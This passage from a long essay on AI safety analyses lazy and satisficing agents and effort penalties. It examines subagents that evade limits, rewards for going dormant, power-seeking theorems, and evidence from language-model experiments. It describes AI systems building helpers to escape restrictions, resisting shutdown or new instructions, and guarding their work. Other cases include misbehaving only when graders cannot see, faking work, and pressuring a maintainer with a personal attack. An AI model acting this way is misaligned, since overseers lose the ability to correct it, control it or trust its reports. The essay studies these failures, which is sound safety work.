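If the penalty covers only the agent's own effort, the agent builds the helper, and together they spend a hundred times as much effort as the task needed. Raising the penalty strengthens the incentive to delegate. At 4 per unit, doing the task directly scores 100 and building the helper scores 460, so the advantage of delegating grows from 90 to 360.

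Linda Linsefors's time penalty has the same weakness. In 2015, Armstrong made the same point about restrictions in general in *The subagent problem is really hard*. If a designer tells an AI to achieve X within a certain number of computer cycles, the AI can create a subagent (another agent that works towards the same goal) without that restriction. A limit on energy fails in the same way. Armstrong wrote that creating subagents that share an AI's goal is almost always a good idea for the AI, whatever the goal is.

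The helper can be dangerous without being a maximiser. One commenter on the 2011 post gave the example of a paperclip machine that builds copies of itself. Such a machine might be unable to plan and still be very hard to stop.

A lazy agent has some reasons not to delegate. The easiest helper for a program to make is often a copy of itself, and the copy has the same limits. Making a helper with the same abilities but different motives may require a training process, and the new agent might not do what the original wanted. A commenter on Armstrong's post added that humans are very capable minds and have found it hard to make subagents. Armstrong replied that people would be much better at it if they could copy and modify their brains, and that a world that has built one AI will contain plenty of tools for building others. Copying also doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a copy whose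 penalty covers only its own effort has as much reason as the original to build a hard-working helper.

In a longer version of their argument, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who claim to have no great ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a friendly genie offered to do it safely. They argue that lazy people are not necessarily easy to satisfy and may leave the world alone only because changing it takes effort. A more capable agent can do more with the same effort.

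They also think that a rule such as "push on reality in this direction" is simpler and more stable than one that requires an agent to push a little, but not too much, and to build nothing else that pushes harder. This is their main reason for expecting laziness to disappear as an AI gets smarter. They present it as a lesson from research on the problem so far, and it is much less certain than the arithmetic about the helper. The second rule is plausibly more complicated, but a complicated rule can last if the agent has no reason to change it. Whether the agent has such a reason depends largely on whether the penalty covers the helper's work.

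### Charging for the helper's work

If the agent's penalty covers everything that follows from its actions, building the helper scores −9,510 and the agent does the task itself. It would also reject a plan to rewrite itself to work tirelessly, because the penalty would include the rewritten agent's effort. Under this rule, an agent that plans ahead has a reason to make sure its successors also limit their effort.

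A penalty that counts a helper's effort works only if the agent accurately predicts that effort before building the helper. If the agent doesn't foresee that the helper will keep checking its work, it may expect the helper to use only 50 units, estimate the total at 60, and build it. A penalty that people impose later, once they know the real effort, comes too late if the agent has already finished and its score no longer affects what it does.

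An effort penalty also requires deciding which effort counts as the agent's, which is harder than deciding where to measure its energy use. In the same 2015 post, Armstrong asks whether a corporation counts as a subagent, or an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. Arbital gives the example of a thermostat, which pushes part of the world towards a particular temperature, so a ban on adding any optimisation would rule out ordinary acts. The aim described on Arbital is a mild agent that is free to build another mild agent, but not one that optimises hard, even if building it takes little effort.

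Armstrong tried to make progress on defining a subagent in January 2016, in *Tackling the subagent problem*. He warned that an AI would exploit any imperfect definition by building a subagent that falls just outside it. For example, a designer might try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI's influence end if the AI stops. The AI could then build powerful subagents that undo their own earlier work if anyone destroys the AI.

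He then considered measuring how much information a possible subagent processes. An agent called Clippy wants a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. Clippy is about to go to sleep, but it can program a robot to open a door. A few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, somebody will announce which door is right. A robot that picks a door at random has a 1% chance of getting the paperclip, and one that listens to the announcement has a 100% chance. The difference indicates how much the robot is deciding for itself.

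If a guard blocks the doors, a robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and an unarmed one has to bargain or trick its way past. The measure would therefore rate the robot with the bomb as the least agent-like, although it is the most dangerous of the three. Armstrong himself expected the approach to fail without some further idea.

Designers might instead accept that the agent will have helpers and try to limit how much those helpers can do. Armstrong thought in 2015 that measures for reducing an AI's impact would help, because they are meant to prevent large effects whether the AI causes them directly or through a subagent. He was less sure they would hold up, and he later wrote a series, *Subagents and impact measures*, on how subagents can get around them.

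The most practical answer may be to take away the agent's means of getting around its limits. His 2016 post mentions restricting an AI to a fixed set of outputs so that it can't create a subagent. Developers can also deny an agent access to its own code. This makes premise 3 of the original argument false without requiring a definition of "subagent", but it relies on the security of the system instead of the agent's motives. It also rules out much useful work, since an agent allowed to write and run programs can probably build some kind of helper.

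### Rewarding the agent for going dormant

Another approach gives the agent a reason to do nothing once the task is complete. At each moment t, the reward is

R(t) = 1 if the task is complete and the agent is passive, and R(t) = 0 otherwise

The agent earns nothing while it works, and any unnecessary activity afterwards interrupts its reward. Unlike a satisficer, which merely has no need to continue, this agent has a reason to stop. It would also need people's permission before doing anything further.

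The formula rewards speed. If the reward runs for 100 hours, an agent that finishes in ten hours collects 90 hours of reward, and one that finishes in an hour collects 99. Like a satisficer that favours the fastest option, the agent may therefore do better by stealing the paperclips than by making them, unless the check on the task covers how the agent got them.

The agent also has a reason to protect the completed work before it goes dormant. Suppose it finishes after ten hours, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will undo the work as soon as it stops. Going dormant immediately is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 on average. If the agent can build a guard that removes the risk in an eleventh hour, building it first is worth 89. The agent then goes dormant, while the guard continues to keep everyone away from the paperclips.

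New instructions cause a similar problem. If people wake the agent and give it another task, the reward stops until that task is complete, so the agent would get more reward if nobody could reach it. A designer could fix this by giving the agent the same reward while it carries out a new instruction, but it would still matter who decides what counts as an instruction.

Tim Tyler considered much of this in 2009. In the later discussion of Armstrong's post, he said a satisficer becoming a maximiser was less of a danger than a satisficer building a resource-gathering "minion", which might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied. His essay *Stopping Superintelligence* suggests that, before being switched off, the agent should enter a quiet state in which its utility depends on *not* doing the things that used to earn it utility. This gives it a reason to tell its subcontractors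 to stop. The essay also suggests that the agent should count any machines it has built as part of its own body and make sure they are off too.

"Off" also needs a careful definition. Tyler notes that an agent that must take no positive action after a certain date may destroy itself to make sure it complies, and in the worst case might use a nuclear bomb to do so. An agent that cares what happens after it turns off has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage things, while one that doesn't care about anything after, say, 2100 has no reason to avoid leaving toxic waste that starts leaking in 2101.

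Tyler thought that these steps would not remove all the risk but should be "pretty effective". That seems too optimistic for an agent that can choose its helpers. His remedy relies on the agent having the right idea of what belongs to it, which Armstrong could not find a way to define. Tyler's last precaution, which needs no such definition, was to avoid leaving the machine running for long without switching it off and inspecting it. He expected people to be reluctant to do this because the machine would be so useful.

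## Whether satisficing agents still seek power

A satisficer might seek power without becoming a maximiser. People usually expect AI agents to seek power because power helps with most goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that this reasoning depends on agents being *retargetable*, not on their being maximisers. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing its utility function redirects its choice. Satisficers are retargetable, and so are agents that try to get the lowest utility they can.

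In this research, an agent has more power when it is better able to achieve a wide range of goals, which usually means that it can still reach more outcomes. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power.

### Pac-Man and the ghost

Turner and Tadepalli's example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. If we replace the game's normal score with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for the three outcomes, there are six ways to assign them, including two in which being killed by the ghost has the highest utility.

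The satisficer has a threshold of 3 and picks with equal probability among the outcomes that reach it. The outcomes worth 10 and 5 always qualify, and the one worth 0 never does.

| Cherry | Apple | Ghost | Maximiser's chance of choosing fruit | Satisficer's chance of choosing fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
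| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both agents choose fruit two-thirds of the time on average. For the satisficer, fruit is more likely than the ghost in two of the six orders and equally likely in the other four. (The paper's caption has fruit strictly ahead in two-thirds of the orders, which is true of the maximiser but not of the satisficer.)

Moving the threshold changes individual rows but not the average. At a threshold of 7, only the best outcome qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like the maximiser. At a threshold of 0, every outcome qualifies, so it chooses fruit with probability 2/3 in every row. Across the six orders, each outcome gets each utility equally often, so an agent that chooses only by utility picks each outcome a third of the time on average. Two of the three outcomes are fruit, so it picks fruit 2/3 of the time on average.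 With 999 kinds of fruit and one ghost, both agents would pick fruit 99.9% of the time on average.

The individual rows matter to a designer who has some control over the utilities. Suppose going left stands for accepting shutdown, and the designer makes it the best outcome. The maximiser then always accepts shutdown, but the satisficer does so only half the time, because a fruit worth 5 is also good enough. If shutdown comes second, the maximiser never accepts it, but the satisficer still does half the time. In this example, satisficing weakens the effect of a good utility function as well as a bad one.

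### When a decision rule is retargetable

The theorem covers any setting that steers an agent's choice, such as its utility function. The *orbit* of a setting is the set of all its rearrangements, like the six rows of the table. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes (the ghost) and B the larger set (the two fruits). An agent *favours* B under a given setting if it is more likely to choose an outcome from B than from A.

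A decision rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, in each orbit, there are n ways of rearranging the settings that favour A, and these meet three conditions:

1. Each rearrangement makes the agent favour B instead.
2. Each resulting setting belongs to the range of settings under consideration.
3. The resulting settings are all different, including those that come from different starting points.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, under these conditions, the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1 in every orbit. The proof is by counting, since each setting that favours A corresponds to n settings that favour B, with no overlap between these groups. The maximiser favours the ghost in two rows of the table. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns these two rows into the four that favour fruit, so n is 2. The satisficer never favours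 the ghost, so it meets the conditions trivially.

An agent that always goes left, whatever its utilities, isn't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli show that a large class of decision rules is retargetable, provided that the rule depends only on the expected utilities of the available options and that B contains n copies of A. B contains n copies of A if n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into part of B, without disturbing the other copies or changing the full list of options. The class includes maximisers, satisficers that choose evenly among acceptable options, and agents that draw a few options at random and take the best.

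Having more options is not enough to meet the requirement about copies. Suppose that going right leads to a choice between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with those chances reversed. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, going right is worth at most 7 when the ghost is worth 9. A maximiser therefore goes left whenever the ghost is worth 9 or 10, which is four of the six ways to assign the utilities, even though there are two options on the right and only one on the left.

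The result also depends on the satisficer choosing among outcomes rather than among moves. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two to driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man agent that moves at random will probably die early, whereas one that picks a final outcome at random will usually have to survive to reach it.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem may not apply to a sequential satisficer, which takes the first acceptable plan it finds. If it starts with what people normally do, its choice depends on the search order as well as on expected utility. Armstrong complained that the definition of a satisficer leaves its behaviour undefined. Turner and Tadepalli assume that it picks among acceptable plans at random with equal probability, and their result needn't hold for a satisficer that chooses differently.

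### Adding an effort cost

Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer has no effort penalty. Their example could be extended with a penalty of 4 for getting either fruit and none for going left. The threshold would still be 3, but it would apply to utility minus the penalty.

| Utilities of cherry, apple, ghost | After the cost | Chance of fruit without the cost | Chance of fruit with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
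| 10, 5, 0 | 6, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 6, −4, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1, 6, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1, −4, 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 5 | −4, 6, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | −4, 1, 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Fruit is now ahead in two orders, behind in two and level in two, so the tendency has disappeared. The penalty changes the two rows in which the ghost is the best outcome. In those rows, the satisficer did worse than the maximiser before the penalty because it sometimes settled for a fruit worth 5, which is no longer good enough.

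The cost works by breaking the symmetry that the theorem relies on. Without a cost, swapping the utilities of the apple and the ghost also swaps how the agent treats them. This is no longer true once there is a cost, because an apple worth 5 then fails the test while a ghost worth 5 passes it.

One could restore the symmetry by treating the totals after the effort penalty as the utility function and rearranging those. But some of the rearranged agents would then be penalized for meeting the ghost and not for getting the fruit. If a designer has fixed the penalty in advance, those agents are outside the range under consideration, and the second condition fails. If the aversion to effort develops in training along with the agent's other values, it's much harder to say which rearrangements are impossible.

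How large does the cost have to be? The table gives the average chance of fruit over the six orders.

| Cost of fruit | Satisficer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 0 | 1/3 |

Lowering the effort penalty from 4 to 2 fully restores the satisficer's tendency to seek power. The protection lasts only while gaining power takes a lot of effort, and that effort tends to fall as agents become more capable. At a penalty of 8, the satisficer never chooses fruit, but it has no acceptable option in the two orders where the ghost is worth 0.

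The example also makes the cost look more effective than it would with more fruits, because there are only two. Suppose instead that there are 999 fruits and one ghost, with utilities from 1 to 1,000 in a random order, and that the threshold is 501. Without a cost, the satisficer chooses a fruit 99.9% of the time. A cost of 450 per fruit rules out about nine-tenths of the acceptable fruits, but around fifty remain, and the satisficer still chooses one of them about 99% of the time. At a cost of 499, only a fruit worth 1,000 is good enough, yet the satisficer still chooses a fruit about 75% of the time on average. At 500, no fruit is good enough, so the figure drops to zero.

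A maximiser responds sooner as the effort penalty rises. At a penalty of 450, it chooses fruit only about 55% of the time, because it takes the ghost whenever the ghost is worth more than the best fruit minus the penalty. The satisficer doesn't make this comparison. Once a fruit passes the test, the satisficer is as likely to pick it as the ghost, however much effort the fruit takes. When there are many ways of using power, an effort penalty may therefore restrain a satisficer that chooses evenly less than it restrains a maximiser. The penalty would work better if the satisficer also preferred the acceptable option that takes the least effort.

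### Quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution

The theorem also covers a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. With one ghost and two fruits, it chooses fruit two-thirds of the time on average, whatever the value of q. With q = 1/3 it is a maximiser, and with q = 2/3 it picks evenly between the best two outcomes, like the satisficer with a threshold of 3. The quantilizer's usual safety limit still holds, but it is useless here because the base distribution is already dangerous if, for example, 999 options in 1,000 involve seeking power.

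A base distribution based on human behavior can break the symmetry much as an effort cost does. Suppose careful people would go left 98% of the time and choose each fruit 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then chooses fruit with probability 0.2 when the ghost is worth 0, 0.1 when it is worth 5, and never when it is worth 10. Across the six orders, the average probability of choosing fruit is 0.1, and fruit is never more likely than going left.

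Turner points out another problem with relying on a base distribution that is safe overall. If most of its plans achieve nothing interesting, people will probably rerun the quantilizer until one does. Suppose that 9,900 plans in 10,000 are useless, 99 are useful and safe, and one is a bid for power. The bid has a base probability of only 0.01%, but it makes up 1% of the plans that do anything. If people keep rerunning the quantilizer until it does something, 1% is the relevant figure. The base distribution therefore has to be safe among interesting plans, which is harder to achieve and to check.

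### From most utility functions to real agents

None of this shows that a real AI would take power from people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power might help with a wide range of goals from the claims that a wide range of agents might therefore pursue it, and that they might pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He agrees that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

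Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Turner and four colleagues about agents that maximise reward. The 2022 paper extends this theorem. He objects that the theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the danger comes from disempowering people. Likewise, in the Pac-Man example, avoiding the ghost is not the same as taking over the maze, and it would take a separate argument to show that Pac-Man would want to take it over.

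In one objection, he replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem's logic most reward functions favour going there. An agent choosing between two fruits and eight dreams based only on their utilities would choose a dream 80% of the time on average. By this reasoning, designers could make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland.

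One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the dreams as much the same and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up on counting. This seems right, and the satisficer is affected too, because the size of the tendency depends partly on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. If someone lists the apple as two outcomes, a red apple and a green one, the average chance of fruit rises from 2/3 to 3/4, although nothing important about the situation has changed.

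Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by rearranging utilities. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but Thorstad could not easily have become that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. In a forum exchange involving Elstner, one participant similarly noted that the theorems concern what happens when someone selects from an ensemble of agents. Another agreed about Turner's own work but thought that work by Victoria Krakovna came closer to showing something about particular trained agents.

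*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier and broader critique, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. They show that a good reward function has many bad rearrangements, but people choose reward functions with some care. The paper also criticises such models for treating an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence of moral understanding, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act when a harmful shortcut was available.

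These criticisms are good reasons not to read the theorems as forecasts. But the theorems still support the narrower conclusion that a threshold alone doesn't make an agent avoid power. If a satisficer is safe, something else must make it safe, such as its utility function, its search order, an effort penalty or its training.

Turner and Tadepalli also say their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. The results are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests, and they don't apply if its decision-making isn't retargetable. But they speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward couldn't send it to another room. An agent that explores better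 can leave, and it will do so if a sword in another room earns more reward than a key in the first.

Turner has since become more reserved about this line of work. The 2022 paper already contains a footnote warning that training on a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get that reward. He later wrote that the 2021 paper had very strongly made the mistake of assuming it does, and that the 2022 paper had done so to a lesser degree. He still considered the newer results informative about agents that choose plans by counting diamonds or paperclips. But he thought the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided, and he was reluctant to publicise a paper that might reinforce them.

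In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that they will. He considers a maximiser whose goals are unknown, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that, given two situations, the agent is more likely than not to choose the one that offers every gamble over outcomes that the other does, plus some more. If that situation extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

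Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking by power can predict all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the result is drawn evenly from the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes prefers the first situation, because it is then certain of a good result instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. The situation that gives more useful power therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

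The incompleteness matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most maximisers to favour seeking such power when they have that chance, unless they already have very good prospects or seeking power has large downsides. He thinks the theory may predict little in a world with many competing agents, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of such power. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

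Tarsney's proofs assume a maximiser, so they don't carry over directly to satisficers. Suppose an agent can have a quiet life worth 0.9 or make a bid for absolute power, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a 60% chance of success, the bid is worth 0.6, so a maximiser turns it down. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 finds both options acceptable and, if it picks between them with equal probability, makes the bid half the time. An effort cost of 0.2 lowers the bid's value to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the satisficer rejects it. But if the agent becomes capable enough to succeed 80% of the time, the bid is worth 0.6 after the cost, and the satisficer finds it acceptable again.

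## What training does to restraint in current AI systems

Developers choose a language model's training data and rewards, but they don't write its decision rule. That rule results from *gradient descent*, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in whichever direction improves its score. A developer who wants an agent that does only enough to meet its goal therefore has to hope that training produces one and that later training doesn't undo its restraint.

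### A surface patch

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training could make a model act lazy. It would talk about not wanting too much work, seem easily satisfied, and turn down at least some suggestions that it build a harder-working successor. They also imagine a far more serious attempt, in which a large international project creates practice problems that penalise an AI for doing more than a task needs or for persisting when the effort is disproportionate.

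Even then, they expect "something like a surface patch". The model would hold back in situations that resemble the practice problems, but not in all its planning. They doubt that the habit would survive once developers had pushed the model until it could cure cancer, or once it could reflect on and change itself. They doubt this mainly because planning without a limit is simpler than planning with one, which is also their general reason for expecting laziness to disappear. They add that nobody knows how to reliably train any particular goal or disposition, including laziness, into a model.

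*Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives two examples of this last point. xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, probably because its instructions asked for diversity. Both problems seem to have come from written instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

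A patch could form even if the claim about simplicity is wrong. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, and can finish some tasks only by bypassing a lock put there on purpose. Graders notice the bypass with probability d and subtract P when they do. Bypassing the lock then earns 1 − dP on average and stopping earns nothing, so training favours stopping only if P is greater than 1/d. If graders notice one case in twenty, the penalty has to be more than twenty times the reward.

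The agent may also have a clumsy way to bypass the lock, which graders notice 90% of the time, and a subtle way, which they notice 2% of the time. With a penalty of 5, the clumsy way has an expected reward of 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 and the subtle way has an expected reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Training now teaches the agent to leave the lock alone when it would get caught and to bypass it otherwise. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the same pattern in a fictional scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Developers keep catching an AI called Alex misbehaving and training against it, which selects for an Alex that misbehaves more carefully, until the developers see no misbehaviour.

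The prediction that trained restraint will be only a surface patch is hard to test, because it mainly concerns superintelligent systems and any restrained model today might not yet have faced enough pressure to lose its restraint. Researchers could test a weaker version by training a model to do only as much as a task requires, then training it on difficult tasks that reward only success, and measuring how much restraint remains.

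Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that many people who seem lazy will grab all the resources they can in a board game. They mean that such people have the drive and lack only the opportunity. But the same people stop when the game is over, and most users would be happy with an agent that stopped when its task was done.

### Lazy and still misaligned

Some sceptics of AI catastrophe expect training to produce lazy systems anyway, though not ones anybody would want. Training rewards work that looks good to whoever grades it, and faking good work is often easier than doing it. In one experiment, a system trained with human feedback to grasp a ball with a virtual claw instead learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. Computation is also expensive, so a company choosing between two models that look equally good will keep the one that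 uses less of it.

On this view, the typical misaligned AI flatters its users and cuts corners. It may fake a safety review, but it wouldn't try to take over the world, because that would be a long, difficult project that would probably fail. A model that used its computation to plot for the distant future would also do worse in training than one that concentrated on the task at hand. If a terrorist asked for a weapon, the AI would probably give an impressive description of one that doesn't work. The sceptics think this future could be full of bad science and mismanaged institutions, but that people would survive it.

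The first half of this argument, that a lazy AI would cut corners, fits the earlier case of models that copied displayed answers to maths problems. The inference that such an AI would leave humanity alone is weaker. Trying to take over is a poor shortcut for a system that would probably fail, but an AI that wants good grades could get them permanently by controlling the graders. If taking control ever required less effort than doing the work, a lazy AI would have a reason to try.

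Developers also close off shortcuts when they find them, which removes the advantage of models that cheated in that way and makes real ability count for more. How long the lazy kind of AI stays dominant therefore depends on how well people can check its work. That varies a lot between fields, since a computer can verify a formal proof but nobody can quickly verify advice on how to run a country.

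Faked work could do serious harm in AI safety research. Redwood Research worries about a model that mostly aims to help and is too weak to take over, but puts so much weight on scoring well that its safety work is sloppy. People relying on that work would then be unprepared for the next, more capable model.

### Overreach in agents people already use

Overreach doesn't always take much effort. Anthropic (2026) mentions an incident in which an autonomous agent proposed a change to a software library and the library's maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision.

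In summer 2026, Anthropic looked for comparable behaviour in simulations with at least fourteen models from six developers, including its own Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A deliberate search for serious misbehaviour under controlled conditions, like this one, can show which failures are possible, but the rate at which it finds them is weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary work.

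Lim and Neo's test of overeager coding agents is closer to ordinary work. Its average scores were low, about 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, but an average can hide rare extremes. In a hypothetical case where 95% of sessions scored 1 and the other 5% scored 9, the average would be 1.4, and a company that ran 10,000 sessions a day would have 500 bad ones. Anyone who deploys agents on a large scale therefore needs to know the scores of the worst few per cent of sessions as well as the average.

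### Language models asked to keep a balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models can keep to a limit over a long session. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, tasks in which more is not always better. They ran ten trials of 100 steps each. At each step the model received the current state and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts to take.

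| Task | What the model should do | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity with a target | Keep it near the target despite random changes | Mostly succeeded |
| Two independent quantities with targets | Keep both near their targets | Often pushed one far above its target, and sometimes neglected one |
| A resource that regrows | Harvest steadily without running it down | GPT-4o mini took too little once the stock was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
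| Two quantities with diminishing returns, and at most ten units a step to divide | Divide the units fairly evenly | Often put all ten units into one quantity |

The failures usually came after a period of good behaviour. In one trial with two targets of 100, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities well for about forty steps. It then kept adding to one that was already too high, and by step 96 that quantity was 232 above its target. This run would have passed a test that stopped at step 40. In another trial, the excess reached 10,978.

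Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the behaviour of runaway optimisers, like the paperclip maximiser. The resemblance is partly superficial, because the rewards in this task fell as a quantity moved away from its target in either direction. An agent that maximised its reward would have stayed at the target of 100.

The behaviour looks more like a language model continuing a sequence of numbers from its own earlier replies than like an agent maximising the quantity. In the run with the largest excess, the model's bigger additions went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and so on, reaching 325 near the end. A maximiser would have asked for a huge amount straight away. In the run that reached 232, the additions towards the end went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3.

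Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this hypothesis self-imitation drift. They also suggest that models fall back on a habit of maximising that they picked up in training, or that long, repetitive sessions shift a model's internal state towards more erratic behaviour. The tasks didn't strictly require a record of earlier steps, because the current state gave the models enough information to act on. Running the tasks again without that record would be a good test of self-imitation, since most of the failures should disappear if that was the cause.

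Another of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's hypotheses concerns how developers combine rewards. If training adds up equally weighted rewards, ten units of A and none of B score the same as five of each, and any extra weight on A makes it best to put everything into A. In one trial of the task with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to A from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 for A and 154 for B. If the value of each quantity were proportional to the logarithm of its total, another unit of B would by then have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of A. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on rewards with diminishing returns of this kind.

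In the LessWrong post *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report that some trials went well to the end, but a model that started to drift usually did not recover. In the task with diminishing returns, an explicit hint about the need for balance helped a lot but did not prevent every failure.

It is hard to say how common these failures are, because the researchers wanted to illustrate types of failure and deliberately gave no overall rates. The results do show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for a while and then ignore it. Both models were far weaker than the best ones of 2026, so finding out whether current models still do this would require repeating the tests.

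Pihlakas and colleagues also cite a study by Seungpil Lee and others in which language models played slot machines. The models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. This result, like Simon's rising aspiration level, suggests that letting an agent decide for itself how much is enough can be dangerous.

### Goals with a set point

The BioBlue tasks come from biology. An animal keeps its temperature within a narrow range, and being too hot is as bad for it as being too cold. This is called homeostasis, and the right level is the set point. A *satiable preference* is similar, except that going past the set point does no harm and merely stops adding anything, as with the capped maximiser's nine paperclips. For a homeostatic goal with a quantity x and a set point s, a simple formula is

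V(x) = −(x − s)²

With a target of s = 100, 150 is as bad as 50 for the agent, so it has a reason not to overshoot. The squared formula also favours balance when there are several quantities. Missing two targets by 10 each gives a loss of 100 + 100 = 200, while hitting one exactly and missing the other by 20 gives a loss of 400.

In an essay quoted by Pihlakas and colleagues, Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have many such goals. Each would have a best zone instead of an endless path of improvement, which lowers the stakes of every single goal and gives the agent less reason to do anything extreme. This is a good answer to an agent that wants ever more of something. It is less good when the world keeps disturbing the quantity, because the average of (x − s)² has two parts:

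average of (x − s)² = (average of x − s)² + variance of x

An agent that is on target on average can still gain by reducing the variance, which measures how much x fluctuates. Suppose an agent controls the temperature of an office, and people opening windows add a variance of 4. Locking the windows would gain it as much as correcting an average error of two degrees. An ordinary thermostat can't lock windows, but a capable agent might find a way. Counting any temperature within two degrees of the target as perfect would remove this incentive on most days, though perhaps not on days with larger swings, such as when someone props the front door open in winter.

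*Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, gives agents a set point of a more unusual kind. The goal is a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, called the *goal prior*. The agent picks the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, which one can write as

G(π) = mismatch between predicted observations and the goal prior + expected ambiguity of the observations

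The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the goal prior gives a 99% probability to seeing a paperclip. If the agent is 90% sure that it will see one, the mismatch is about 0.14. At 99% the mismatch is zero, and at 99.99% it is about 0.009. Unlike the maximiser that kept inspecting, the agent therefore has no reason from this part of the formula to raise its confidence beyond 99%. However, the ambiguity part gives it a separate reason to seek clear observations, which could bring back some of the inspecting.

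In *Effects of dynamic goal prior specification on grid-world agent trajectories*, Kouw varied four qualities of the goal prior, which he called laziness, vagueness, indifference and dynamicity, in an agent of this kind as it moved around a grid. Laziness and vagueness had a large effect on the agent's behaviour, and the other two had only a small one.

*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) compared hard goals with soft ones, which are less strict about where the agent should end up. In a grid of nine squares, agents with a soft goal reached the final corner 15% of the time, and agents with a hard goal 14.2%. Softening the goal didn't make agents less successful, though the test was small, with only ten agents in each group. Intermediate goals along the route made more difference, helping agents learn faster and do better overall.

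These experiments are encouraging because a designer can increase an agent's laziness and see its behaviour change. But the designers wrote the goals directly into the agents. A language model has no goal prior that anyone can edit like this, so the results leave open whether training could make it similarly lazy.

### Paying an AI what it wants

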